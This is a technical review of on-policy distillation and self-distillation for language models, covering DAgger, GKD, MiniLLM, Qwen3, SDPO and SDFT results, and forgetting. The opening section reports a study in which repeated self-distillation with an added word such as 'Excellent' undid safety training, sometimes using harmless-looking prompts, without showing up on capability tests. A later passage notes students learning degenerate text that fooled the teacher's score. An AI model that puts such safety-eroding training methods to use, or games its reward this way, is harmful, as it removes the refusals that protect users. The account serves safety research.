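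The symbol $\text{sg}$ means that training treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed, so only the student's side moves. This is context distillation with full token probabilities. In the on-policy version, the student writes the answer and the direction of the KL divergence is reversed:

$$L_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \text{sg}[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})]\big)$$

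After every update, the new model becomes both the next teacher and the next student. The table shows how often the resulting models complied with the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, none of which were in the training set. The extra text was always "Excellent".

| Training prompts | Version | Qwen3 14B | Phi-4 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 31% | 26% |
| 20 harmful | Off-policy | 97% | 94% |
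| 20 harmful | On-policy | 47–57% | 47–57% |
| 10 harmful, 10 ordinary | Off-policy | 84% | 94% |
| 10 harmful, 10 ordinary | On-policy | 48% | 98% |
| 5 harmful, 15 ordinary | Off-policy | 72% | 90% |
| 5 harmful, 15 ordinary | On-policy | 14% | 75% |
| Specially selected harmless | Off-policy | 83% | 70% |
| Specially selected harmless | On-policy | 53% | 70% |

(The range for on-policy training on harmful prompts covers both models.)

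The off-policy Qwen model received only 120 updates, from six passes through the 20 prompts. The words "I like Owls" also raised compliance, to as much as 89% off-policy and to 73% for Qwen on-policy. "Do not help with my request" did not produce misalignment. When a simulated user praised the model's refusals, compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64% off-policy and 55% on-policy.

On-policy training did less damage in most of the comparisons, but differences in learning rate may explain part of this apparent advantage. With the harmful prompts and "Excellent", the off-policy runs used learning rates three to five times as high as the on-policy runs. Phi-4 reached 98% on-policy with a half-and-half mixture of prompts, far more than with harmful prompts alone, and that run also used a learning rate five times as high.

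### Why the teacher has to change

Two control experiments show that the models became unsafe only when the teacher changed along with the student. Abdel Sadek and colleagues fine-tuned the original models on the teacher's first 20 answers, all of them safe, and compliance fell slightly. They then ran off-policy distillation keeping the original model as the teacher throughout, and compliance did not rise.

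A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model begins 99% of its answers to harmful requests with its usual refusal, and the word "Excellent" lowers the log-odds of that opening by 0.5. If the teacher stays fixed, a student that matches it perfectly begins 98.4% of its answers with the refusal and then stops changing. If the student becomes the next teacher and the word has the same effect in each round, the shifts add up, and after ten rounds only 40% of the answers begin with the usual refusal.

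The researchers suggest a similar explanation. Their models changed most in the first few tokens of an answer, where earlier studies found that safety training has most of its effect. Merely adding "Excellent" to the prompt did not make the original models more compliant. The researchers hypothesize that a small shift away from the usual opening may be enough to start the process, but they have not worked out which texts trigger it.

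### How far the result reaches

Several features of the experiment make the effect look larger than it would be in practice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues chose the stage of each run when the model was most misaligned, after excluding models that had begun to write nonsense. SORRY-Bench also counts any attempt to comply, however useless, such as one model's guide to killing a polar bear, which recommended a broadsword and obsidian-tipped arrows. On StrongREJECT, which scores how harmful an answer is, the models trained off-policy on selected harmless prompts reached only 24% and 21%.

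Those harmless prompts were also far from typical, since randomly generated ones did not lead to misalignment in preliminary tests. To find prompts that did, the researchers used answers from an already misaligned model and calculated which prompts would push the current model towards similar answers. This shows that harmless training data can cause misalignment, but not that developers are likely to assemble such data by accident.

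Finally, nothing filtered the outputs. Once the models began to comply with the 20 harmful requests, they trained on their own unsafe answers. A judge that rejected those answers might have slowed or stopped the process, though the researchers did not test one. It would have helped less with the selected harmless prompts, because a model's answers to those can be harmless even as it becomes less safe elsewhere. Ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the problem, because the misaligned models from the main experiment did as well as before on grade-school mathematics and on following instructions.

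## On-policy distillation: a teacher scores the student's own attempts

In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' on-policy runs, the student wrote each answer and the teacher only scored its tokens. *On-policy distillation* generally works this way, although the teacher is usually a different, stronger model. It addresses a weakness of SFT called *exposure bias*. During SFT, the text before each token comes from a dataset, but in use it comes from the model. If the model makes a mistake that never occurs in the dataset, it has to continue from text unlike any it trained on, which makes another mistake more likely. *KDRL* (2025) notes that this problem is especially severe for reasoning models because their outputs are long.

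Filtered self-training has a milder version of the problem. The model writes its own training texts, but the filter discards every attempt in which it made a mistake and didn't recover. The model therefore sees how to recover from a mistake only in cases where it already did so.

### Errors that compound

The usual analysis comes from robotics and games, where a program learns by imitating an expert. Suppose the learner picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations that the expert encounters. If every mistake left it in a familiar situation, it would make about $T\epsilon$ mistakes in $T$ steps. But a mistake can lead to a situation the expert never encounters, and the expected number of mistakes can then reach $T^2\epsilon$, as *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains. With an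 error rate of 1 in 10,000 and 1,000 steps, the expected number is 0.1 in the first case and can reach 100 in the second.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner acts, the expert supplies the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner retrains on everything collected so far. After enough repetitions, the extra cost is at most roughly $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate on the situations collected during training and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can't recover from a mistake, $u$ grows with $T$ and the advantage disappears. In Ross and colleagues' tests, DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

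For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. A teacher model can serve as the expert, and is convenient because it can give next-token probabilities after any text.

### Generalized knowledge distillation

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, applied this idea to language models in a method they call generalized knowledge distillation (GKD). A share $\lambda$ of the training texts comes from the current student and the rest from a fixed dataset:

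$$L(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{data}}\big[D(x,y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[D(x,y)\big]$$

$D(x,y)$ is the gap between the teacher's and the student's next-token probabilities, averaged over the positions in $y$. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary distillation, and $\lambda = 1$ gives fully on-policy distillation. The teacher's feedback is useful only once the student can write passable text, so training starts from a student that has been through SFT.

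Agarwal and colleagues distilled a T5 model with about 3 billion parameters into T5 models with 77 million to 800 million. Averaged over the student sizes, on-policy training improved the students 2.1 times as much as standard distillation did in summarization, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in grade-school mathematics. They also combined the distillation loss with RL, which is easy because both use the student's samples. In summarization, this both reduced made-up content and improved the summaries.

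### Forward and reverse KL

GKD leaves the measure of the gap open. Write $\pi_T$ for the teacher. At one position, summing over the possible next tokens $v$, the two main choices are

$$\text{forward: } \sum_v \pi_T(v)\log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)} \qquad\quad \text{reverse: } \sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

Forward KL is large when the student gives too little probability to something the teacher would write, while reverse KL is large when the student writes something the teacher would not. The difference matters when the student is too small to copy the teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher assigns a probability of 0.495 to each of two good continuations, A and B, and 0.01 to a bad one. One student puts nearly all its probability on A, while another covers both A and B but gives more probability to the bad continuation.

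| Student | A | B | Bad | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Covers both | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

Forward KL is lower for the second student, even though that student goes wrong 30% of the time, and reverse KL is lower for the first. Agarwal and colleagues found that outputs became less diverse as they moved from forward to reverse KL, and that the best choice of divergence depended on the task.

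For whole outputs, SFT on a teacher's texts minimises forward KL, so people often associate forward KL with off-policy training and reverse KL with on-policy training. But at a single position, either KL can be computed on text from either model. In the main GKD comparison, the students trained with forward KL on summaries and mathematics solutions they had written themselves.

### Early problems with the teacher's score

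Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, minimised reverse KL over whole outputs with a policy gradient. Each token's weight included the teacher's verdict on everything the student wrote after it. This caused three problems, and the researchers found a fix for each:

- The weights were noisy, because errors in early tokens affected everything after them. The researchers calculated each token's immediate contribution exactly and sampled only the later effects.
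- Small students learned to write degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, that the teacher scored highly. Mixing 20% of the teacher's probabilities into the sampling suppressed this.
- The total score favoured short answers, and students began to return empty ones. Dividing by length removed the incentive.

With these changes, the method beat standard distillation in almost every comparison, for students from 120 million to 7 billion parameters. On one test set, GPT-4 gave a LLaMA-7B student's answers 76.4% of the score it gave human-written ones. Students trained on the teacher's texts reached 73.6%, and the 13-billion-parameter teacher reached 79.0%.

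### The algorithm, token by token

The version that Thinking Machines popularised in 2025 is simpler, because it scores each token without regard to what follows. It has five steps:

1. The student answers a batch of prompts, and developers record the probability it gave to each token it wrote.
2. The teacher reads the answers and returns the probability it would have given to each of the same tokens.
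3. The difference between the two log-probabilities becomes the token's *advantage*, the weight that RL gives it.
4. An RL update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.
5. The updated student answers new prompts.

If the teacher gives the token at position $t$ a probability of $p_T$ and the student gives it $p_\theta$, both after reading the same preceding text, the token's advantage is

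$$A_t = \log \frac{p_T}{p_\theta}$$

Suppose the student chooses between two tokens, giving them probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Writing the first token gives an advantage of $\ln(0.1/0.6) \approx -1.79$, a penalty, and writing the second gives $\ln(0.9/0.4) \approx 0.81$, a bonus. Weighted by how often the student writes each token, the average penalty is $0.6 \times 1.79 - 0.4 \times 0.81 \approx 0.75$, which is the reverse KL at this position. The advantage is therefore the negative of a one-sample estimate of the reverse KL.

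A single sample gives a noisy estimate, here either 1.79 or −0.81 when the true value is 0.75. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its model of that name, says such estimates often made training unstable. DeepSeek therefore calculates the KL over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. Storing that many probabilities for every position would take too much memory, so its system saves the teacher's final internal activations and recomputes the probabilities from them when needed.

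The teacher can score all the tokens of an answer in one pass, whereas writing the answer would take one pass per token. It can also score unfinished answers. Many RL programs already penalise departures from a reference model, and Thinking Machines points out that replacing that model with the teacher can be a one-line change.

### One score per token

| Method | Who writes the training text | Feedback |
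|---|---|---|
| SFT on a teacher's texts | Teacher | A target for every token |
| Filtered self-training | Earlier version of the student, or the student with a hint | Accept or reject each output |
| RL with a correctness reward | Current student | One score per output |
| On-policy distillation | Current student | One score per token |

If a 1,000-token solution goes wrong at token 200, GRPO gives all 1,000 tokens the same negative weight, including the 199 good ones. A teacher scores each token separately, so its scores can show where the solution went wrong. Thinking Machines illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. A small Qwen3 model treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher, a much larger Qwen3 model, most heavily penalized the tokens that began a misguided line of reasoning. It barely penalized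 the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the earlier tokens.

Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means behaviour the teacher considers likely. But the teacher judges each token given the text before it, and once a phrase has repeated several times, another repetition may well be the most likely continuation. This limit of the score would explain the degenerate text in Gu and colleagues' experiments. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, also warn that even a capable teacher can mislead a student that has already gone wrong.

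They also describe a weakness of scoring only the tokens that the student wrote. A penalty makes one token less likely but does not identify a better one. If the teacher would write a word 90% of the time and the student gives it a probability of 0.0001, the student will try it about once in every 10,000 times it reaches that point. Developers therefore often start with SFT on the teacher's texts, which makes such words more likely, then switch to on-policy distillation.

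### What it costs

The Qwen team at Alibaba trained its smaller models in this order. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the experiment that drew the most attention to the method. The team started with a model distilled from a teacher's texts and continued its training in two ways.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
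| Then RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation scored higher than RL with a tenth of the compute. However, the 1,800 hours apparently leave out the compute used to train the teacher. One of the two teachers for the small models was Qwen3-235B-A22B, and RL had already raised its AIME 2024 score from 70.1% to 85.1%. Distillation saves compute for a developer that has such a teacher and wants several smaller models, but this result doesn't show that it can replace RL altogether.

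Thinking Machines reproduced the result with public tools. SFT on 400,000 prompts with answers from another reasoning model brought Qwen3-8B-Base to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. The researchers estimated that continuing SFT instead would take about 2 million prompts to reach the same score. On-policy distillation used 9 times less computation than that estimate if the teacher's texts already existed, and about 30 times less if the developer had to generate them.

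However, nobody ran the SFT on 2 million prompts. The figure is extrapolated from a trend in which each further gain takes several times as much data as the last. The saving would be larger if the trend had flattened, and could be smaller with better data. Thinking Machines cites an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek that reached 86% through off-policy distillation alone, so that approach can exceed 70%.

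In a second experiment, which needed no extrapolation, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched its teacher in under 10 steps, and the researchers estimated that distillation used 50 to 100 times less computation than RL overall. They think RL uses most of its computation to search for a good strategy, and that once one model has found it, another can learn it quickly. The method also needs few prompts. Training on 5,120 attempts at a single mathematics problem brought the student close to the teacher's AIME score.

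### The same model as its own teacher

A stronger teacher is not always available, least of all to a developer training the strongest model. In early 2026, three groups independently proposed using the student itself as the teacher, with extra information in its prompt. The teacher uses that information to score attempts that the student wrote without it.

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), in which the teacher gets a worked solution to the problem. The teacher is told to understand the solution and then solve the problem in its own way, but instead of generating an answer, it receives the student's attempt and gives its probabilities at each position. The loss works like the on-policy loss in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, with two differences. The teacher stays frozen at its original weights, and the gap between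 teacher and student is measured with a divergence halfway between forward and reverse KL.

The table gives average accuracy in percent on four sets of competition problems. The SFT models trained on the worked solutions directly.

| Model | Original | SFT | GRPO | OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3 | 49.6 | 49.6 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.8 | 28.0 | 30.5 | 30.4 |

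The gains are small, and OPSD's lead over GRPO is at most a point. The efficiency result is stronger. OPSD used one attempt of about 2,000 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000 each, and Zhao and colleagues report that OPSD needed four to eight times fewer tokens overall. Later results vary widely. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026), OPSD raised a Qwen3-8B model from about 20% to 30%, while a GRPO run stayed near 20%. But *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 12.9% to 2.5% on AIME 2024.

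**Feedback instead of a solution.** A program that fails its tests usually produces an error message, which ordinary RL reduces to a score of zero. In *self-distillation policy optimization* (SDPO), the teacher is the same model as the student, but the teacher's prompt includes the error message and, if another attempt in the same batch succeeded, that attempt too. In a simple example from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), the student writes a function that lists the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The teacher then disagrees with the student mainly at the part of the code that sets the end of the range.

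On recent competitive programming problems, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO raised it to 41.2%. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Part of the benefit came from the feedback itself, since SDPO still beat GRPO, though by less, when the researchers averaged the token scores into one score per output. On science and tool-use tasks without feedback messages, the teacher saw only successful attempts, and SDPO averaged 70.2% against GRPO's 66.6%.

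**Demonstrations.** Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use an expert's example answer $c$, in a method they call self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). They also explain why the teacher's score can serve as a reward. Gai and colleagues' formula gives the best policy $\pi^*$ for RL with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for leaving the current policy $\pi_k$. Solved for the reward, it becomes

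$$r(x,y) = \beta\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_k(y \mid x)\big] + \text{constant}$$

The policy $\pi^*$ is unknown, but a model given a good example may come close to it. Replacing $\pi^*$ with $\pi_k(y \mid x,c)$ turns the reward into the advantage from the algorithm above, summed over the tokens and multiplied by $\beta$. This substitution is reasonable only if the example makes the model much better without moving it far from the original model. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the right tool call 42% of the time without an example and 100% of the time with one. With the example, it was 0.68 nats from the original model, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the examples.

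SDFT can also teach new facts. The researchers trained models on articles about natural disasters in 2025, which could not have appeared in the pretraining data. The model trained with SDFT answered 89% of questions about them fully correctly, compared with 80% for SFT. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 98% and 80%. A student with no prior information about an event will almost never generate the right details by chance, so scoring only the tokens it generated would probably have taught it little. SDFT compares the student's and teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary, and forward KL worked best, which pushes the student towards words it gives too little probability compared with the teacher.

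SDFT took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. It was also hard to use SDFT to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons first.

### STaR's hint on different trajectories

These methods reuse the hint from STaR's rationalization, but the hinted model scores the student's attempts instead of writing new ones. Suppose a student adds two numbers that it should have multiplied. STaR discards the attempt and trains on a hinted solution that probably never makes this mistake. OPSD keeps the attempt, gives the addition a low score, and can teach the student what to write after the mistake.

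Two of the groups tested whether this matters. Hübotter and colleagues had the teacher write solutions with the feedback in its prompt, then fine-tuned the student on the successful ones, much as STaR would. This reached 42.7% on the programming problems, 6 points below SDPO, although it required twice as many generations. A better teacher cannot explain the gap, because SDPO also reached 48.8% with a teacher frozen at its original weights. SDPO's richer signal could explain it, since SFT copies single tokens while SDPO compares probabilities. Shenfeld and colleagues controlled for that possibility on the tool-use task by matching the student to the teacher's full probabilities on texts the teacher had written. The result was still worse than matching them on the student's own texts.

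The hint still affects what the student learns. SDFT students sometimes began answers with "Based on the text..." when they had been given no text, because the teacher had been given one and scored such phrases highly. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly solved this, but Shenfeld and colleagues call it a heuristic fix. The model also has to be good enough to use the hint. With a 3-billion-parameter model, SDFT did worse than SFT on science questions, but it led by 4 points at 7 billion parameters and by 7 at 14 billion. SDPO also did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

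### Who uses it

Many published training recipes now include on-policy distillation, often to combine several models into one. Developers first train a separate specialist for each skill, usually with RL. A single student then answers prompts for all the skills, and the specialist for each skill only scores the student's answers. MintAct instead combines its specialists by fine-tuning on their filtered outputs.

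DeepSeek merges skills in DeepSeek-V4 mainly through on-policy distillation, with more than ten teachers. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialist teachers, including ones for safety and for declining to answer when unsure. *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven, which score only the tokens the student wrote. Neither Solar Open 2 nor Motif 3 uses any other reward at this stage. The newest example, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), describes two teachers, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) cites reports on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2, which use versions of the technique. Smaller developers can use it through common tools such as Hugging Face's TRL and Thinking Machines' Tinker, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*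 (2026).

DeepSeek says the method avoids the performance loss that often comes from averaging the specialists' weights or training one model on all the tasks with RL. Others doubt that the method is always necessary. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a finding that well-tuned off-policy distillation does as well as on-policy distillation when there are several teachers, and that merging weights recovers most of the gains. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) argues that a fixed set of student-written outputs often works better for distillation than fresh ones.

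## Off-policy and on-policy training compared

The simplest test of off-policy training uses no filter, hint or second model. In the Thinking Machines experiment described earlier, SFT on Qwen3-32B's own unfiltered answers to prompts from the Tulu 3 chat dataset made the model worse at following instructions. Steadily lowering the learning rate during training kept the score from falling indefinitely, but it did not recover.

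### Why a model's own samples can harm it

Thinking Machines suggests that this happens because each finite batch differs by chance from the model's distribution, so the stored answers are slightly out of date after the first update.

Suppose a model opens its answers in two ways, each half the time. A batch of 100 answers will typically contain about 55 of one and 45 of the other. SFT moves the model towards that split, and the next batch moves it again. But once the model has drifted, the stored answers also pull it back towards its starting point, because the SFT loss on them is lowest when the model matches its original distribution. Random drift alone should therefore level off at a size that depends on the learning rate.

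This noise arises because SFT trains on single sampled tokens. If training instead used the original model's full probabilities at every position, the student would match the teacher exactly at the start and no batch would change the weights, regardless of who wrote the text. On-policy distillation from the original model also starts with an advantage of zero for every token. The experiment therefore doesn't show that fresh samples prevent the damage. Training on the stored answers with full probabilities would distinguish between the two explanations, but Thinking Machines did not try it.

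The part of the explanation about stale data is better supported, because drawing new answers each epoch mostly prevented forgetting in *Retaining by Doing*. This result does not test the part about finite batches, since fresh samples also come in finite batches and the filter had already changed the distribution. Harm is also not inevitable, since simple self-distillation improved coding models with unfiltered samples, though it drew them with altered sampling settings.

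### Restoring lost behaviour

Thinking Machines also used on-policy distillation to repair a model. The researchers wanted an assistant that knew their company's internal documents, so they trained Qwen3-8B on them and tested how well it knew them and how well it followed instructions.

| Qwen3-8B | Questions about the documents | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
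| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The chat data came from Qwen3-8B itself, which had answered Tulu 3 prompts before it was trained on the documents. Mixing in these answers limited the loss of chat ability more than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B did. However, no mixture kept the full 85%. With LoRA, the model learned less from the documents and still lost some of its original behaviour.

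For the repair, the original Qwen3-8B acted as the teacher and scored the damaged model's answers to Tulu 3 prompts. This restored four of the six lost points. Knowledge of the documents rose by five points even though this stage used no documents, perhaps because the model got better at answering questions. Developers can use the same approach if they have kept an earlier version of a model that behaved as they wanted. But no run used SFT on the original model's answers for the repair, so the size of the advantage over off-policy training is unknown.

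### Forgetting and distance from the original model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a general cause of forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models per method with different settings, then compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between the new task and old abilities. SFT used fixed answers from outside the model, while GRPO used only a reward for success, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. As GRPO improved on the new task, scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed. Those scores fell as SFT improved on the new task, most severely when that task was mathematics.

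The proposed law is that forgetting depends on how far the trained model $\pi$ has moved from the original $\pi_0$, measured on prompts from the new task $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

To test this over many runs without much compute, the researchers used a small network and a task with handwritten digits. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even one, and any odd digit for an odd one. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had also learned to classify. The divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71%.

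The digit task shows how equally accurate models can differ in distance. Suppose the original network sees an even digit and gives "4" a probability of 0.5, "8" a probability of 0.2 and odd digits the rest. A network that always answers "8" is then 1.61 nats from the original, and one that always answers "4" is 0.69 nats away. Keeping both answers in their original proportions reduces the distance to 0.36. (These figures use $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, the opposite direction, which predicted forgetting almost as well.)

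A correctness filter aims at exactly this closest solution. Write $q^*$ for the original distribution with its wrong answers removed, and $a$ for the share of original outputs that pass. Any distribution $q$ that gives only correct answers satisfies

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_0) = D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,q^*) - \log a$$

The first term on the right is zero only when $q = q^*$. In theory, one perfectly fitted round of filtered self-training therefore makes the smallest change that leaves a model always correct. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the small network on labels chosen to minimise the divergence, it forgot even less with SFT than with RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network also matched RL's trade-off. Training on off-policy data can therefore preserve old abilities if the data's distribution is close enough to the original model's.

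The researchers also asked whether RL forgets less because it samples from the current model or because it learns from wrong answers. On the chemistry task, they tried an algorithm that sampled from the current model and trained only on correct answers, which is filtered self-training with new samples at every step. It behaved like GRPO, while an offline algorithm that learned from both right and wrong answers behaved like SFT. The difference therefore came from sampling from the current model. However, the offline data came from outside the model, so the result does not isolate the effect of stale self-generated data.

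### Stored samples from the same model

*Retaining by Doing* compares off-policy self-training with SFT on correct answers from Llama 3.3 70B and with GRPO. For self-training, the researchers sampled five answers per prompt from the initial model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two epochs. The table gives the average drop in score, in percentage points, for two small models on tasks other than the one they trained on, with their divergence from the original model in brackets. The arithmetic task was to reach a target number using a given list of numbers.

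| Model and training task | SFT on own answers | SFT on larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction following | 6.9 (52.4) | 26.2 (61.1) | 1.6 (2.6) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, general knowledge | 34.6 (39.3) | 28.9 (48.4) | 0.3 (4.1) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, arithmetic | 25.3 (796.7) | 24.2 (1254.7) | −0.6 (70.6) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, instruction following | 3.0 (25.0) | 6.2 (47.8) | 0.6 (1.5) |
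| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, general knowledge | 14.0 (3.0) | 11.9 (9.2) | 0.5 (0.4) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, arithmetic | 19.5 (896.1) | 29.5 (846.6) | 0.9 (34.9) |

GRPO stayed closest to the original model and forgot least in every row, as the law predicts. The law fits the two kinds of SFT less well. In four of the six comparisons between them, the model that had moved further from the original forgot less. Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52.

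Training a model on its own correct answers still caused severe forgetting, even though the ideal target of this training is the always-correct distribution closest to the original model. This may be because the model overfit the few stored answers for each prompt. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth reduced the forgetting, but the model then underperformed on the target task, even with ten epochs instead of two.

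To test the effect of generating new answers each epoch, the researchers trained two Qwen models on instruction following or general knowledge until they matched the target accuracy of models trained with SFT on the larger model's answers. In another test, models trained with SFT on outputs collected during a GRPO run learned marginally less than those trained with GRPO and forgot only slightly more. Those outputs were a stored dataset, so retention doesn't strictly require the student to write its own training text.

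The result may seem surprising, because RL corresponds to minimising reverse KL, which tends to commit to some good outputs and abandon others. Simple bell curves illustrate what could happen. If the model is a single curve over its old knowledge, it has to move away from that knowledge to learn a new task, and reverse KL causes slightly more forgetting than forward KL. If the model already has a second curve, reverse KL can move that one to the new task and leave the first in place, whereas forward KL takes probability away from the first. Reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the new task was too far from the second curve. The second case is probably closer to practice, because a language model has many kinds of behaviour, but this is only an intuition.

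### Who should write the training text?

Hübotter and colleagues give the closest comparison between off-policy self-training and on-policy distillation. They tested SDPO against SFT on the hinted model's successful programs and also measured forgetting. The first column below is the training task, and the others test abilities that training did not target.

| Training | Programming | Instruction following | Hard chat prompts | Creative writing | Knowledge |
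|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
| SFT on hinted successes | 42.7 | 83.7 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 61.9 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 82.2 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 62.3 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 83.2 | 12.3 | 11.1 | 62.9 |

The average on the last four tests fell by 2.1 points after SFT and by 1.1 after SDPO. SFT's extra forgetting was small and uneven. More than half of the one-point difference comes from creative writing, and SFT preserved instruction following slightly better than either on-policy method. SFT's shortfall on programming is much clearer, but it could come from SDPO's richer signal rather than from the source of the training text.

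Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *Disentangling Self-Distillation*. In 1,200 runs with Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral 3 3B, the teacher always saw a worked answer and the student always learned from the teacher's full probabilities, but either the student or the teacher wrote the text. On ordinary tasks such as tool use and chemistry, which of them wrote the text made little difference to learning.

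The other two tasks contradicted what the models had already learned. One used base-nine arithmetic without indicating the base, and the other rotated the compass so that "down" meant one step to the left. On these tasks, teacher-written text raised accuracy by a median of 8 points more than student-written text did. A student that keeps calculating in base ten rarely reaches a point where the teacher can demonstrate the new rule.

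Retention on general benchmarks differed by a median of less than one point between the two sources of text, on both kinds of task. This is the best evidence that student-written text does not always protect old abilities. Learning from full probabilities may provide some of the protection that other studies attribute to on-policy sampling. SFT on the worked answers still produced the most learning on most tasks, but it usually lowered retention by 3 to 21 points. Most forms of self-distillation preserved more general ability than SFT did at the same level of learning.

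### The choice of teacher

On-policy distillation can also make a student forget. In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen base models on mathematics with different teachers, then tested these students on seven benchmarks of other abilities. Some teachers were copies of the student already trained with SFT or RL. The table gives the change from the base model in percentage points.

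| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | Qwen2.5-7B, other | Qwen3-8B, maths | Qwen3-8B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on external solutions | +9.8 | −4.5 | +16.0 | −2.8 |
| RL | +6.5 | +0.2 | +14.1 | +0.8 |
| On-policy, RL-trained teacher | +6.2 | −0.2 | +14.2 | +0.8 |
| On-policy, SFT-trained teacher | +2.2 | −2.7 | +13.0 | −4.1 |
| On-policy, Qwen3-14B base teacher | −0.8 | −1.3 | +0.2 | −1.1 |
| On-policy, same model with solution | −0.6 | −0.5 | −3.0 | −0.1 |

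Students of RL-trained teachers learned almost as much as their teachers and kept their other abilities. Students of SFT-trained teachers lost abilities as their teachers had, and the Qwen3-8B student forgot more than its teacher. Larger base models were poor teachers despite being stronger. Xu and colleagues also cite *Denser ≠ Better*, a 2026 paper on the limits of on-policy self-distillation, as evidence that retention varies widely with the teacher's set-up.

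These experiments also include a clear exception to the law in *RL's Razor*. When Qwen3-8B taught Qwen2.5-7B, the student's predictions on mathematics problems changed only about one-seventh as much as under RL, but its predictions on the other tasks changed about three times as much, and its accuracy on those tasks fell by 2.7 points. Different models answer differently on every subject, and learning another model's way of answering mathematics problems can change unrelated answers. Across methods, changes on the other tasks tracked forgetting more consistently than changes on mathematics did, so developers still need to test old abilities directly.

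Even a teacher's stylistic choice of first word can affect how well the student learns. The SFT-trained teachers had learned to begin with words such as "Okay" and "Alright", which were not among the student's 16 most likely first words. Ignoring the teacher's score for the first token raised the student's math scores by an average of 3.4 points.

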